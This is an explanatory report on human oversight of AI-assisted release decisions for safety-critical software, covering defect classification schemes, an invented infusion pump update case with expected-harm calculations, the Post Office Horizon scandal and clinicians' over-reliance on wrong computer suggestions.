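# Human oversight of AI outputs in safety-critical software: release decisions, accepted defects and accountability

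## What a release decision is and where AI enters it

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. It runs infusion pumps, car brakes, aircraft flight controls and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. A release decision is the decision to put a particular version of such software into use. Nearly every version goes into use with some defects that its developers know about and others that nobody has found, so whoever approves it accepts a risk on behalf of the patients, drivers or passengers who will depend on it. AI systems now write part of the code, the tests and the reviews that the approver relies on.

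A release has several steps, and usually several people carry them out. *System Engineering the Mission Critical Software Release Decision* (Woods, 2010), a doctoral dissertation aimed mainly at US defence projects, lists four steps: analyse the decision, decide, obtain approval, and carry out the release. Experienced engineers make the recommendation after checking that the team followed its own process and that the software can do its job. A release manager chooses when to release, and a programme manager makes the final decision on changes to the system. The release authority is the person or board entitled to approve a release and accept the remaining risk. Woods remarked in passing that the engineers' recommendation may rest partly on the output of a tool, "which probably contains software itself". Today that tool may be a language model that has read the code for the engineers.

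### Why software goes out with defects

A modern infusion pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code, according to *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Nurses run that code under countless combinations of drug, rate, battery state and order of button presses. Woods argues that testing every conceivable operating condition would cost too much and is impossible in any case. Testers therefore choose a sample of conditions, observe how the software behaves in them and infer something about the rest. How much they can infer is a separate statistical question. Some defects still reach pumps in use. Manufacturers carried out 87 infusion pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, and the FDA concluded that many of the underlying problems appeared to come from deficiencies in design and engineering.

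Repairing a defect changes the software, and the change can introduce a new fault. In February 2026, *FDA flags critical software issue in infusion pumps*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the FDA had put a set of software faults in Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump into its most serious recall class. The faults affected version 5.10.1 and earlier, and hospitals had to upgrade to version 5.10.2. About ten weeks later, the company wrote to customers about a problem in version 5.10.2. According to the FDA, a pump running that version could report a false battery-health value, typically 69%, raise a battery-depletion alarm and shut down unless someone reconnected it to the mains. The timing does not prove that the repair created the battery fault, which may have been older. The April 2026 recall of the Plum Solo pump is more suggestive, because the FDA listed its cause as "Software Design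 Change". That pump could fail to warn a clinician that a programmed dose broke a soft limit.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Until a hospital installs a correction, its staff keep working with the old version. On the Ivenix pump, that meant keeping it plugged in during use and never entering a rate with two leading zeros. Such precautions work only if every nurse on every shift remembers them. Holding back an update over one small flaw also delays the fixes it contains. Delay costs the manufacturer money too, and Woods names making money as the number one reason to release software. A release authority who is told that waiting is too expensive should ask whether the burden would fall on the manufacturer or on the people using the old version.

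The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft and their equipment in the United States, can grant approval while some recorded problems are still open. *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022), a voluntary FAA guidance document, defines an open problem report as a recorded problem that has not reached the state "closed" at the time of approval. Under the guidance, if a problem could lead to a serious failure condition and the applicant has no sufficient mitigation or justification, the applicant should resolve it before approval. An open defect becomes an accepted defect only when someone with authority decides to release the software with it and records the reasons, so a defect on a list that nobody read before the release is not an accepted defect.

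### The basic vocabulary

One of the Ivenix faults is simple enough to help define the main terms. If a clinician enters a rate with two leading zeros and presses "back" or "OK", the pump can go into a fail-stop alarm with a frozen interface. MedTech Dive reported that this could delay or interrupt therapy if the reprogramming stops a running infusion.

A **defect** is a flaw in the requirements, the design, the code or a learned model that can make the system behave wrongly. In this case, the defect is whatever in the pump's software mishandles the zeros. A **failure** is an event in which the system does not do what it should, here the freeze. The defect may remain in the pump for years without causing a failure if nobody types the zeros.

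A **hazard** is a system condition that can lead to harm, such as an infusion that has stopped while the patient still needs the drug. A nurse may prevent the harm by hearing the alarm and fetching another pump within a minute. **Severity** is how bad the harm would be if it occurred. A short gap in fluids is a nuisance for a patient who can drink, but the same gap in a drug that maintains blood pressure can kill. The same defect can therefore differ greatly in severity between two wards, so the code alone is not enough to judge severity.

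**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place, and the release authority accepts it. Even with the alarm working, the warning letter on the noticeboard and a spare pump in the cupboard, a tired nurse might still type two zeros at the worst moment.

Companies and regulators do not all use these words the same way. The FAA, for instance, uses "error" to mean a mistake in requirements, design or implementation that could produce a failure, which is close to what "defect" means here.

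### Three places where AI enters

*AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) describes the use of generative AI in requirements, architecture, coding, testing, review, operations and maintenance. Mandl and Mandl call the arrangements around the model the "harness". It determines what information the model receives, which actions it may take, how people and tools check its results and where a human still has to decide. The kind of output the AI has produced matters most to someone approving a release, because approval means something different for each kind.

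*AI writes the code or the tests.* A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and repairs code with little human involvement. Mandl and Mandl cite Google's 2024 report that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed. The approver can read the code, run it or send it back, as with a colleague's work. The approver is asked to approve the change itself and, where a model also wrote the tests, the claim that those tests would have caught the faults that matter. Checking this takes time. In a randomised study, experienced open-source developers working in repositories they knew well took longer with AI support than without it. Mandl and Mandl note that the researchers put this down partly to the work of reviewing and correcting suggestions. The tools have improved a good deal since, but a person still has to review the code.

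When AI reviews code, judges test results or sorts defects, the approver receives its conclusion, for example that the code has no visible faults, that a test failed because of the test bench, or that a new defect duplicates an old and harmless one. Approving a release on this basis means accepting the model's judgement, often without seeing the material behind it. A defect that the model wrongly marked as a duplicate may never reach the approver. The approver therefore needs evidence of how often the tool misses problems, and on what sort of code. Engineers call this tool qualification, which means showing that a development or testing tool can be trusted for the job that its output replaces.

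*An AI model is part of the product.* Suppose a pump used a learned model to predict that a line was about to block. No programmer wrote that behaviour directly, so if the model misses blockages in small children, there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining might improve the predictions for children but make those for adults worse. The approver of such a pump has to accept a measured error rate and the claim that the data used to measure it resemble the patients the pump will treat.

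All three can occur in one product. If the release record contains only the note "AI was used", the approver cannot tell whether to inspect the work, the tool or the data.

### The test oracle

A test needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called the test oracle. Suppose a tester sets a pump to 50 millilitres an hour and collects 49.2 millilitres after an hour, which is 1.6% too little. The test passes if the requirement allows a deviation of 5% and fails if it allows only 1%. The oracle here is a tolerance from a requirements document, but it could also be a formula, the output of an older version of the software or a nurse with a measuring cylinder.

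A false oracle rejects correct behaviour or accepts wrong behaviour. Accepting wrong behaviour is more dangerous for a release because the test passes. A model that writes tests from the code can easily make this mistake, because it can take the expected answer from what the code currently does. If the code is wrong, the test will pass until an engineer corrects the code, and then it will fail.

Good oracles are not enough if the tests check too little. Mandl and Mandl cite EvalPlus, in which Liu and colleagues applied stricter test cases to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems for AI models, and found that the original tests had overestimated how well the models performed.

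### Responsible, accountable and liable

Responsibility, accountability and liability are distinct, though people often use the words interchangeably. Someone is responsible for a task if it was their job to do it. Someone is accountable for a decision if they have the duty to explain it and bear its consequences. Liability is the legal form of accountability, under which a court or regulator can make the liable party pay compensation or face a penalty. For the same defect in a pump, an engineer may be responsible for running the display tests, the release authority accountable for the decision to ship, and the manufacturer liable to an injured patient.

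The FAA's guidance on open problems divides the work similarly. The company at each level, from a single component up to the whole aircraft, should manage its own problem reports. The applicant for approval is responsible for the overall process across all levels, so it cannot rely on a supplier's list alone. This responsibility is what this report calls accountability.

A coding agent can take over tasks, but people remain accountable for the work because the agent cannot lose its job, appear before an inquiry or pay damages. Mandl and Mandl take a compatible view of heavily automated development. They see human work shifting toward steering, review and control, with humans still responsible. Theories of responsibility disagree about whether it is fair to hold a reviewer to account for work that no person could have checked in the time allowed.

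### The main standards

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, dates from December 2011 and is still the version that the FAA recognises in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The work in progress that the FAA (2026) listed in June includes a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, but no successor to DO-178C.

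IEC 62304 sets out the life cycle of medical device software, and the version in force is the 2006 text as amended in 2015. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, reported in July 2026 that a second edition was still in committee draft and might not appear until 2029. The standard's scope statement, in IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A manufacturer that fully complies with IEC 62304 therefore still has to decide whether to release the device.

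ISO 14971 covers risk management for medical devices. Its 2019 edition replaced the 2007 one, as Brennan reported in *Newly Revised ISO Standard Will Help Device Manufacturers Address Risk Management* (2019). ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion document from June 2026 for devices that contain a learned model, adds considerations specific to machine learning without creating a new process, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

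ISO 26262 covers functional safety in road vehicles. Its December 2018 edition has been under revision since October 2024, according to the project page for DIN's *Road vehicles*. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast the new edition for 2027.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and committees in particular industries base their own standards on it. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on a third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Two of the changes are directly relevant to AI-assisted releases. In the part on software, the IEC adds requirements on regression testing, which means rerunning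 tests after a change to see whether it broke something, and on the off-line tools that help produce the software. An AI test writer would plausibly count as such a tool.

### An invented case: the infusion pump update

In an invented case, a manufacturer has an update ready for hospital infusion pumps that deliver 4 million infusions a year. A coding agent wrote the change, one AI model wrote the tests, and another reviewed them. The pumps contain no learned model, so AI enters only as author and reviewer. On the planned release day, three defects are open.

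In D1, the rate display can freeze, so a nurse may read a number that no longer matches what the pump is delivering. The release authority first needs to know whether the pump still delivers the right dose while the display is frozen. Similar real cases include the Ivenix freeze and the Plum Duo fault described in the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction* notice. The Plum Duo's software could make the pump unresponsive, and the FDA also placed its recall in the most serious class. At 4 million infusions a year, a freeze affecting one in 100,000 would happen about 40 times a year.

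In defect D2, the log timestamps are wrong after a clock change. The drug still flows correctly, but a doctor who uses the log to time the next dose could be off by an hour, as could an investigator who later reconstructs what happened to a patient.

D3 is a single test that is not traced to a requirement. Nobody has seen the pump malfunction because of it, and calling it a "defect" stretches the word, since it is strictly a gap in the evidence. The test may check something that nobody asked for. It may also belong to a requirement that someone changed or deleted, in which case the release authority cannot use its pass as evidence that the pump does what it is now supposed to do.

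## Recording and classifying the defects that are known

The release authority for the invented pump update will see D1, D2 and D3 as entries on a list. Someone has described each defect, judged how serious it is and decided who can read about it, and a mistake in any of these steps carries through to the release. Aviation has detailed guidance on such lists. The FAA's circular on open problem reports, AC 20-189, shares nearly all its technical content with its European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) equivalent, *AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020). Neither document applies to pumps, but the method carries over well.

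### From a recorded problem to a closed one

A problem report in this guidance can record a defect in the code, odd behaviour of the product, a departure from the development plans and standards, or a deficiency in the project's documents and data. D3, the test that nobody has traced to a requirement, therefore belongs in the same system as D1, the frozen display.

The FAA gives a report four possible states:

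- **Recorded:** someone has documented the problem.
- **Classified:** someone has put it in a category under an agreed scheme.
- **Resolved:** engineers have corrected or fully mitigated the problem and verified the result, but no formal review has confirmed it.
- **Closed:** a formal review has confirmed that the resolution works.

Under the guidance, a problem report is resolved, but not yet closed, once the fault has been repaired and the test has passed. If approval comes before the review, it counts as an open problem report. EASA adds that closing a report normally requires documented authorisation, such as sign-off by a change control board. It also advises teams to classify reports early, even if only provisionally, so that they can first address those that could affect safety. A review board would typically assess the effects of leaving a more serious report open, while problems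 that affect only documentation can go through ordinary peer review.

### Choosing the class

The FAA scheme has four classes. A *Significant* problem may lead to a Catastrophic, Hazardous or Major failure condition, the three most severe categories on aviation's scale, or may affect compliance with the operating rules. A *Functional* problem affects, or could affect, a function of the product. A *Process* problem is a departure from the development process that cannot affect safety or function. A *Life Cycle Data* problem is a deficiency in the project's documents or data that was not caused by a process failure.

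These definitions overlap, since every Significant problem is also a functional one. The guidance therefore gives each report only the highest class that fits. For example, EASA requires anyone who wants to label a missing requirement as Life Cycle Data, the class for documentation problems, to confirm first that none of the higher classes applies.

Uncertainty about a defect's effect also raises its class. EASA gives the example of a requirement that the team did not completely verify because its process broke down. Until the team finishes the verification, it must classify the report as Significant or Functional, not Process, because nobody yet knows whether the unverified behaviour is safe.

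A safeguard can lower a problem's class if it exists and the party classifying the problem controls it. If the safeguard belongs to another party, the FAA allows it to count only when that party has validated it and it remains acceptable for the approval in question. EASA gives the example of a loss of thrust, which the engine manufacturer treats as a minor engine effect but which may be much worse for the aircraft. Unless the manufacturer can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no more than minor, it should classify the problem as Significant, and it usually records its assumptions in the engine's installation manual. Any supplier whose problem might be Functional in one installation and Significant in another should likewise choose Significant.

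Pump manufacturers are in much the same position as the engine maker. If a manufacturer classifies a frozen display as minor because nurses also check the level in the bag, it is relying on checks it doesn't control. The hospital controls how often nurses make those checks, and on a short-staffed night shift they may not make them at all. Under the aviation rule, the manufacturer could count the checks only after confirming them with the hospitals.

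A problem's class directly affects approval, because the FAA's rule on resolving serious problems before approval applies to the Significant class. Deciding whether a mitigation or justification is strong enough to leave such a problem open is a separate and harder judgement.

### What the regulator and the user get to see

Once the reports are classified, the applicant prepares a summary report for the affected parties, and for the authority if it asks. Each entry identifies the problem and the affected component or process, describes the problem in terms those parties can understand, and gives its class, the conditions under which it occurs and any known links to other open reports. For Significant and Functional problems, the entry also covers mitigations, justifications and restrictions on use. For the two lower classes, the applicant must justify the claim that the error cannot affect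 safety or function.

Suppliers of separately authorised equipment may leave some reports classed as Process or Life Cycle Data out of the summary if the installer does not need them for approval. The authority can still request them, but the installer may never see a problem that was given one of these low classes.

In medical devices the list goes to the regulator. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends what a manufacturer should submit before it markets a device. The FDA defines an unresolved anomaly as a defect that remains because the manufacturer considered it appropriate not to fix it, on a rationale based on risk. That is close to an accepted defect, and narrower than an open problem report, which may be open for any reason. For each anomaly the manufacturer should give:

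- a description
- how it came to light and, where possible, its root cause
- an evaluation of its effect on safety and effectiveness, including how operators use the device
- the outcome of that evaluation
- the reason for leaving it unfixed.

For D1, the part about operators matters most. It obliges the manufacturer to consider how long a nurse would go on trusting a number that has stopped changing. The FDA also warns against unrealistically low estimates of how often software will fail. Where nobody can estimate the probability properly, the FDA suggests setting it to 1, which for D1 means assuming that the display will freeze and working out what follows. The manufacturer should also tell users about work-arounds "where appropriate" and mention those notices in the submission.

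NASA's *7.27*, a topic in the US space agency's software handbook, grades defects by consequence alone, on a scale of five:

1. Catastrophic, which includes any loss of life or injury.
2. Critical, such as damage to equipment that affects its performance.
3. Moderate, such as an essential capability that still works through a known work-around.
4. Minor, such as an inconvenience to operators.
5. Communications or editorial, such as an incorrect comment in the code.

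NASA expects a defect left unfixed at launch to come with an Operations Note, which describes how the people running the mission can work around it and the burden it will place on them. NASA also advises projects to track the number and severity of these notes. That seems sensible for any product, because ten work-arounds that are each easy to remember may be too many for one person on one shift.

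Aviation's summary circulates among the companies that build and install the equipment, the FDA's list goes to its reviewers, and NASA's notes go to operators. None of these documents is intended for patients or passengers.

The list must also include defects the team inherited. NASA's *SWE-203* requires project managers to assess the reported defects in every bought-in, open-source or reused component, and extends this to compilers and code generators. (For security flaws, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has its own rule on known vulnerabilities.) A coding agent that adds an open-source library to the pump also adds that library's known bugs, and somebody has to check how they could affect the pump. NASA's *SWE-202*, the companion requirement on severity levels, warns assurance staff not to assume that the severity ratings on an inherited list still apply in the new product.

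### Classifying the three pump defects

None of the aviation or space schemes binds the manufacturer in the invented case, but applying them shows what each defect's label depends on.

| Defect | FAA class | FDA anomaly list | NASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, frozen rate display | Significant | Listed | 1, if a wrong reading can injure a patient |
| D2, wrong timestamps after a clock change | Significant until the manufacturer knows how hospitals use the log | Listed | 5 by NASA's own example, 1 if a mistimed dose can injure |
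| D3, test not traced to a requirement | Functional or Significant until someone finds the requirement | Probably not listed | 5 at first sight |

D1 is the easy one. A nurse who trusts the wrong number may leave a dangerous rate running.

The aviation rule for suppliers puts D2 in the higher class because the manufacturer does not control whether the pump is sold to a ward where doctors time doses from the log. The lowest level may be fair on most wards, and NASA's handbook gives "wrong time zone" as an example of that level.

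How D3 should be classified depends on the test's history, which someone can look up. If the test is left over from a deleted feature, D3 is a Life Cycle Data problem and nearly harmless. If the requirement changed and the test did not, the pump may contain behaviour that nobody has verified, as in EASA's example. Either way, D3 would probably be missing from the FDA's anomaly list, since the FDA defines an anomaly as a departure from expected behaviour and nobody has observed one in the pump. A reviewer would have to notice D3 as a gap in the records that link requirements to tests.

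The FAA also asks for a search for relationships between open reports, and D1 and D2 are related in an important way. Suppose, still in the invented case, that the clocks went back during the night but the pump's log stayed on summer time. The pump is giving a patient 50 millilitres an hour of a drug that maintains blood pressure, and the display freezes at 50. At 02:30 a mistyped program step cuts the real rate to 20, and the patient's pressure starts to fall. A nurse comes at 03:00, reads 50 on the display, writes it on the chart and looks elsewhere for the cause. By 04:00 the display has recovered.

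The next day an investigator compares the chart with the log. The chart has a reading of 50 at 03:00, and the log records the rate change at 03:30 because its clock is an hour ahead. The two are consistent, so the investigator concludes that the display was right and that the pump had nothing to do with the fall in pressure. Correct timestamps would have put the change at 02:30, half an hour before the nurse read 50, and made it obvious that the display had frozen.

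D2 therefore removes the evidence of D1. If the manufacturer uses hospital investigations to estimate how often the display freezes, the estimate will be too low. D2 also undermines an argument for giving D1 a lower grade. NASA lists "incorrect data on screen but log file contains correct data" as only Moderate, but while D2 remains open, the pump does not meet the condition of a correct log on the nights after a clock change. The release authority would not learn how D2 affects D1 from two separate entries, each assessed by a different engineer.

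### How classification goes wrong

People have reasons to prefer a low class. Moving a report from Significant to Functional removes an obstacle to approval. At NASA, a high-severity defect also brings extra work, because *12.00 Software Non-conformance or Defect Management Activity Overview* lists a requirement to assess the development process after each one. A week before the deadline, an engineer may sincerely come to think that the frozen display was never that serious. The class should therefore change only when a new technical fact justifies it, and the record should keep the old class beside the new one, with that fact, the date and the name of the person who made the change.

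When categories are loosely defined, two honest people could classify the same problem differently. NASA reproduces one organisation's scheme as an example, and it mixes how much harm a problem does with how urgently managers want it fixed. The lowest category, for instance, is for work to do if time and budget permit. Legal mandates and data integrity appear in both the critical and the high category. Assurance staff at NASA are supposed to confirm that a project has defined its levels before testing starts, and then to check whether people are applying them correctly. Defining the levels first makes it harder to adjust the definitions to suit the defects found.

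Merging duplicate reports can also hide a defect. Suppose one nurse reports that the pump's display froze after a battery change, and a second reports a freeze after silencing an alarm. The descriptions are nearly identical, so someone merges the second report into the first. Engineers find a fault in the battery routine, repair it, verify the repair and close the report. The pump still freezes after an alarm is silenced, but that defect no longer has an open record. Two reports are duplicates only if they have the same technical cause, and a shared symptom is weak evidence of that. Until the cause is known, the reports should stay separate but linked.

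Defect reports are sometimes closed without anyone having verified the repair. This can happen when a developer changes the status together with the code, or when a project moves to a new version and starts a new list. NASA notes that its internal programmes typically close defects for one build and open new records for the next, and it warns against losing or misclassifying records in the process. A coding agent can also write a repair, write and run a test, and mark the report closed within minutes. In the FAA's terms, such a report is at best "resolved", and only if the test checks the right thing.

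### Letting AI sort the reports

A large project may receive thousands of reports, and a language model can read them all, propose a class for each and suggest which ones to merge. Accuracy, the share of reports classified correctly, is a nearly useless measure of such a tool. For example, if 20 of 2,000 reports are Significant, a tool that puts ten of those in a lower class and classifies everything else correctly is 99.5% accurate but misses half of the Significant reports. A reviewer who checks only the ten reports that the tool flagged as Significant will find none of these errors.

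Checking a random sample of the rest is of limited help. If the reviewer reads 100 of the 1,990 reports in the lower classes, there is about a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten missed ones.

The relevant error rate is the share of Significant reports that the tool puts in a lower class, measured on the manufacturer's own past reports after people have carefully classified them. A rate measured on web browser bugs, for example, would be of little use for a pump. The tool uses the text of a report, but severity often depends on facts outside the text. A model trained on schemes like NASA's could plausibly classify "Log timestamp wrong after clock change" as an editorial matter, because the text doesn't mention that a doctor times doses from the log.

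People should therefore choose what to recheck based on its possible consequences. For the pump, a person should read every report that touches the dose, the alarms, the display, the clock or the log, whatever class the tool gave it. A person should also check each of the tool's proposed downgrades, merges and closures against the original report before confirming it, because the tool's summary may omit the detail that made the case different. Someone who knows the product also has to search for links like the one between D1 and D2. A tool might suggest possible links, but not if it handles each report separately.

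### Horizon and the log of known errors

All of this assumes that the people who depend on the software eventually learn what is on the list, which did not happen at the British Post Office. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, went into branches from 1999. Its faults made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches liable for the shortfalls. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (Press Association, October 2026). Some went to prison and some took their own lives.

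Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in the Horizon system, so the supplier had done at least part of the recording that this section describes. Subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls could not check the log to see whether the same symptom had appeared elsewhere, and neither could the lawyers defending those taken to court over the system's output. The High Court gave its judgment on the "Horizon Issues" some twenty years after the first installations, on 16 December 2019 according to the legal blog obiterj (2025).

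An accounting system would probably not have counted as safety-critical under any of the schemes above. But the public inquiry found that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides, according to a July 2025 Guardian headline that obiterj reproduces. A scheme that covers only physical injury would have missed that harm.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not finished reporting. Its first volume, from July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation, so it does not establish who knew about which error and when. The inquiry plans to publish the remaining volumes together. A year after the first volume, its chair was still giving updates on the rest (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Lloyd reported that compensation had passed £1.7 billion, paid to 14,000 people, by the end of September 2026.

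The pump's log could cause similar harm on a smaller scale. If a hospital doubts a nurse's account of a night shift, the log will look like neutral evidence, even though its times will be wrong by an hour after a clock change. The hospital's investigators and anyone representing the nurse therefore need the warning about D2, as well as the engineers who service the pump.

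## Deciding whether a known defect may ship

D1, the frozen rate display in the invented pump update, belongs in the most serious class under aviation's scheme. The class shows how much scrutiny D1 needs. The decision to ship also depends on the manufacturer's other options and on what hospitals would keep using in the meantime.

### The choices

The manufacturer has five options:

- **Repair now:** engineers correct the defect and repeat the affected tests before the update goes out.
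- **Ship with a restriction or warning:** the update goes out, and the manufacturer tells hospitals where not to use it or what to check.
- **Ship and repair by a fixed date:** hospitals get the update now and a second one later.
- **Withdraw the feature:** engineers switch off the part that contains the defect and release the rest.
- **Do not ship:** hospitals keep the old version.

Withdrawal is easy to overlook, because the team has usually spent months on the feature. If the freeze comes from a new large-digit display, going back to the old display would remove D1 and keep everything else in the update. Going back also changes the software, so the team would have to retest it.

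In practice, organisations often decide less carefully. Woods lists informal methods such as "Bunch Of Guys Sitting Around a Table" and "Squeaky Wheel Gets The Grease". Safety engineers have more disciplined tests for whether a risk is acceptable, and the three below are widely used.

### When a risk is acceptable

*A fixed risk limit* is a number that the risk must stay below. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that work activities should impose on a member of the public. ISO 14971 lets medical device manufacturers set their own criteria. As with severity levels, a manufacturer should set them before it knows which defects it has. The limit should apply to all the defects together, because ten defects that each stay just below it could add up to a risk well above it.

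*As low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, comes from British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Under this test, whoever creates the risk must take a precaution unless its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A precaution whose burden somewhat exceeds its benefit is therefore still required. The law sets no ratio at which disproportion becomes gross.

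Under the third test, a new system must be *no worse than what it replaces*. French railways use a version called *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), which allows a new system to be worse in one respect if it is better in others. The test is practical because the old system usually has a record, but a poor replacement will pass if that record is poor.

### Working out the pump case

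Suppose, in the invented case, that D1 is new in this update and would occur in one infusion in 200,000, which is 20 times a year. Nurses fail to notice 5% of the freezes, and 5% of the unnoticed freezes cause serious harm. The manufacturer could ship now and repair D1 after three months, a quarter of a year. The expected number of serious harms from D1 is then:

20 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125

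If the manufacturer made 80 decisions like this one, it should expect one serious harm.

The update also repairs an alarm fault that causes 0.4 serious harms a year in the version hospitals now use. Holding the release for three months, until D1 is repaired, would leave the alarm fault in place and lead to 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 expected serious harms, eight times as many as shipping now.

The share of freezes that nurses miss is probably the most important estimate. If that share is *p*, the expected harm from shipping is 20 × *p* × 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.25*p*. This reaches 0.1 when *p* is 0.4, so shipping is better only if nurses miss fewer than 40% of freezes. The estimate of how often freezes occur has a similar margin, since D1 would have to occur 160 times a year, instead of 20, for the two options to have the same expected harm.

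The decision also depends on how soon the repair can reach hospitals. A second update containing the repair might take three months to arrive. In that case, if engineers could repair and retest D1 within 11 days, holding the first update until the repair was ready would be slightly safer than shipping at once. A coding agent may write the repair in an afternoon, so most of the 11 days would go on testing. If the first update ships with D1 and the repair is repeatedly postponed, the benefit of shipping early shrinks. D1 causes 0.05 serious harms a year, so after two years it would have caused as much harm as the three-month delay.

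Averaged over 4 million infusions a year, the risk of serious harm per infusion is 1 in 80 million from D1 and 1 in 10 million from the old alarm fault. If the manufacturer's fixed limit were 1 in 50 million, D1 would pass and the version already in use would fail. Two defects like D1 would together exceed the limit. The update also passes the "no worse" test overall, although its display is worse than the old one.

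ALARP requires the manufacturer to look for further precautions even when shipping is better than waiting. Suppose a warning and an on-screen reminder would cut the share of unnoticed freezes from 5% to 2%, preventing 0.0075 serious harms over the three months. If preventing one serious harm is worth £2 million, the precaution is worth £15,000. If it cost £50,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the manufacturer would struggle to argue that a cost just over three times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and should probably pay.

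A rule based on severity alone could lead to the opposite decision. NASA's *R039*, a handbook page on problems that independent reviewers find in mission software, advises projects to fix problems at the two highest severity levels immediately and to require objective evidence, such as new test results, before closing them. This rule suits a spacecraft still on the ground better than a pump, because nobody has to rely on an older faulty version while the spacecraft waits for a fix.

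### When the repair is faulty

The calculation has so far assumed that repairs work. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a post on a software development blog, quotes the software measurement specialist Capers Jones as estimating that about 7% of defect repairs introduce a new defect. For very complex and poorly structured programs, the figure has exceeded 20%. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, by Yin, Yuan and colleagues, studied incorrect repairs in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a mature commercial operating system, so the problem is not limited to careless teams. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examined cases in which repairing one regression, a feature that had stopped working after a change, introduced another.

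For the pump, the repair of D1 arrives after three months under either plan, so its chance of being faulty does not favour one over the other. The repair of the alarm does make a difference, because shipping now exposes patients to it three months earlier. Assume a 7% chance that it contains a new defect causing *H* serious harms a year. The cost of shipping becomes:

0.0125 + 0.07 × 0.25 × *H*

This equals the 0.1 figure for waiting when *H* is 5, which would make the botched repair more than 12 times as harmful as the alarm fault it replaced. If the chance of a bad repair is 20%, the two are equal when *H* is 1.75, still more than four times the harm of the old fault. Shipping remains the better choice after this correction, but by a smaller margin.

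The same rates can justify leaving a minor defect alone. If a defect can't hurt anybody, repairing it adds some risk without making the software safer, so the repair may as well wait for a release that the team will test thoroughly anyway.

Jones's figures describe software in general and predate coding agents, so the manufacturer should not assume they hold for repairs an agent writes. It can count how many of the agent's past repairs on its own pumps led to a new problem report, as long as it includes reports that arrived months later.

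### Objections to the calculation

The estimate of 20 freezes a year can be challenged because nobody has used this version on a ward yet. For such cases, the FDA suggests assuming a failure probability of 1, which directs attention to what happens after a freeze. Here, 1 freeze in 400 leads to serious harm. Applying the assumption literally to every infusion would give 4 million freezes and 10,000 serious harms a year, which is not a realistic forecast.

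Setting D1's probability to 1 helps to compare shipping with waiting only if the manufacturer treats the alarm fault the same way. If it uses the alarm fault's recorded frequency instead, the comparison would favour the old version almost every time. It is more useful to check whether the tests can rule out 160 freezes a year, the rate at which the decision changes. If they can't, the calculation does not support shipping.

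A moral objection is harder to answer. The patients harmed by D1 would generally not be the ones the alarm fault would have harmed, so the manufacturer would be endangering some patients to protect others, without asking any of them.

One reply is that nobody knows in advance who will be harmed, and each patient faces a lower risk with the update than without it. A patient who understood the figures would choose the update. Because the manufacturer made both versions, it also bears some responsibility for harm the old alarm causes while it delays the update.

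This reply fails if the risk falls on a particular group. Suppose D1 would seriously harm only patients receiving drugs that maintain blood pressure, who account for 200,000 of the 4 million infusions. Their risk from D1 would be 1 in 4 million per infusion. If the harm from the alarm fault is spread evenly over all patients, their risk from the old version is only 1 in 10 million. These patients would have good reason to refuse the update because it would increase their risk, even though it would make the average patient much safer.

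In this example, the objection leads to a better plan. The manufacturer could ship the update but tell hospitals to keep the old version on pumps that deliver those drugs. Those pumps would keep the alarm fault for three months, causing an expected 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.005 serious harms, compared with 0.0125 if the update shipped to everyone. D1 would seriously harm no other patient. Hospitals would have to keep two versions of the pump apart, which may be impossible where wards share equipment. The manufacturer would not have found this option by looking only at the total for all patients. A release authority should therefore ask for the expected harm by group and set a limit on the risk to any one group before minimising the total.

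### Will the user notice?

The favourable result for D1 depends on nurses noticing 95% of the freezes. Research on clinicians who receive wrong computer outputs gives reason to doubt such a high figure.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms alongside a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly fell sharply:

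| Experience | Normally correct | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group was wrong 54.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion. If nurses missed frozen displays at that rate, shipping the pump update would cause about 0.136 expected serious harms, and waiting would be better. The tasks differ, because mammograms are difficult to judge. Even without a wrong suggestion, the very experienced readers made mistakes in nearly 18% of cases. A nurse can check a pump by looking at the drip chamber, but has to think of doing so, and has little reason to if the display has been right for years.

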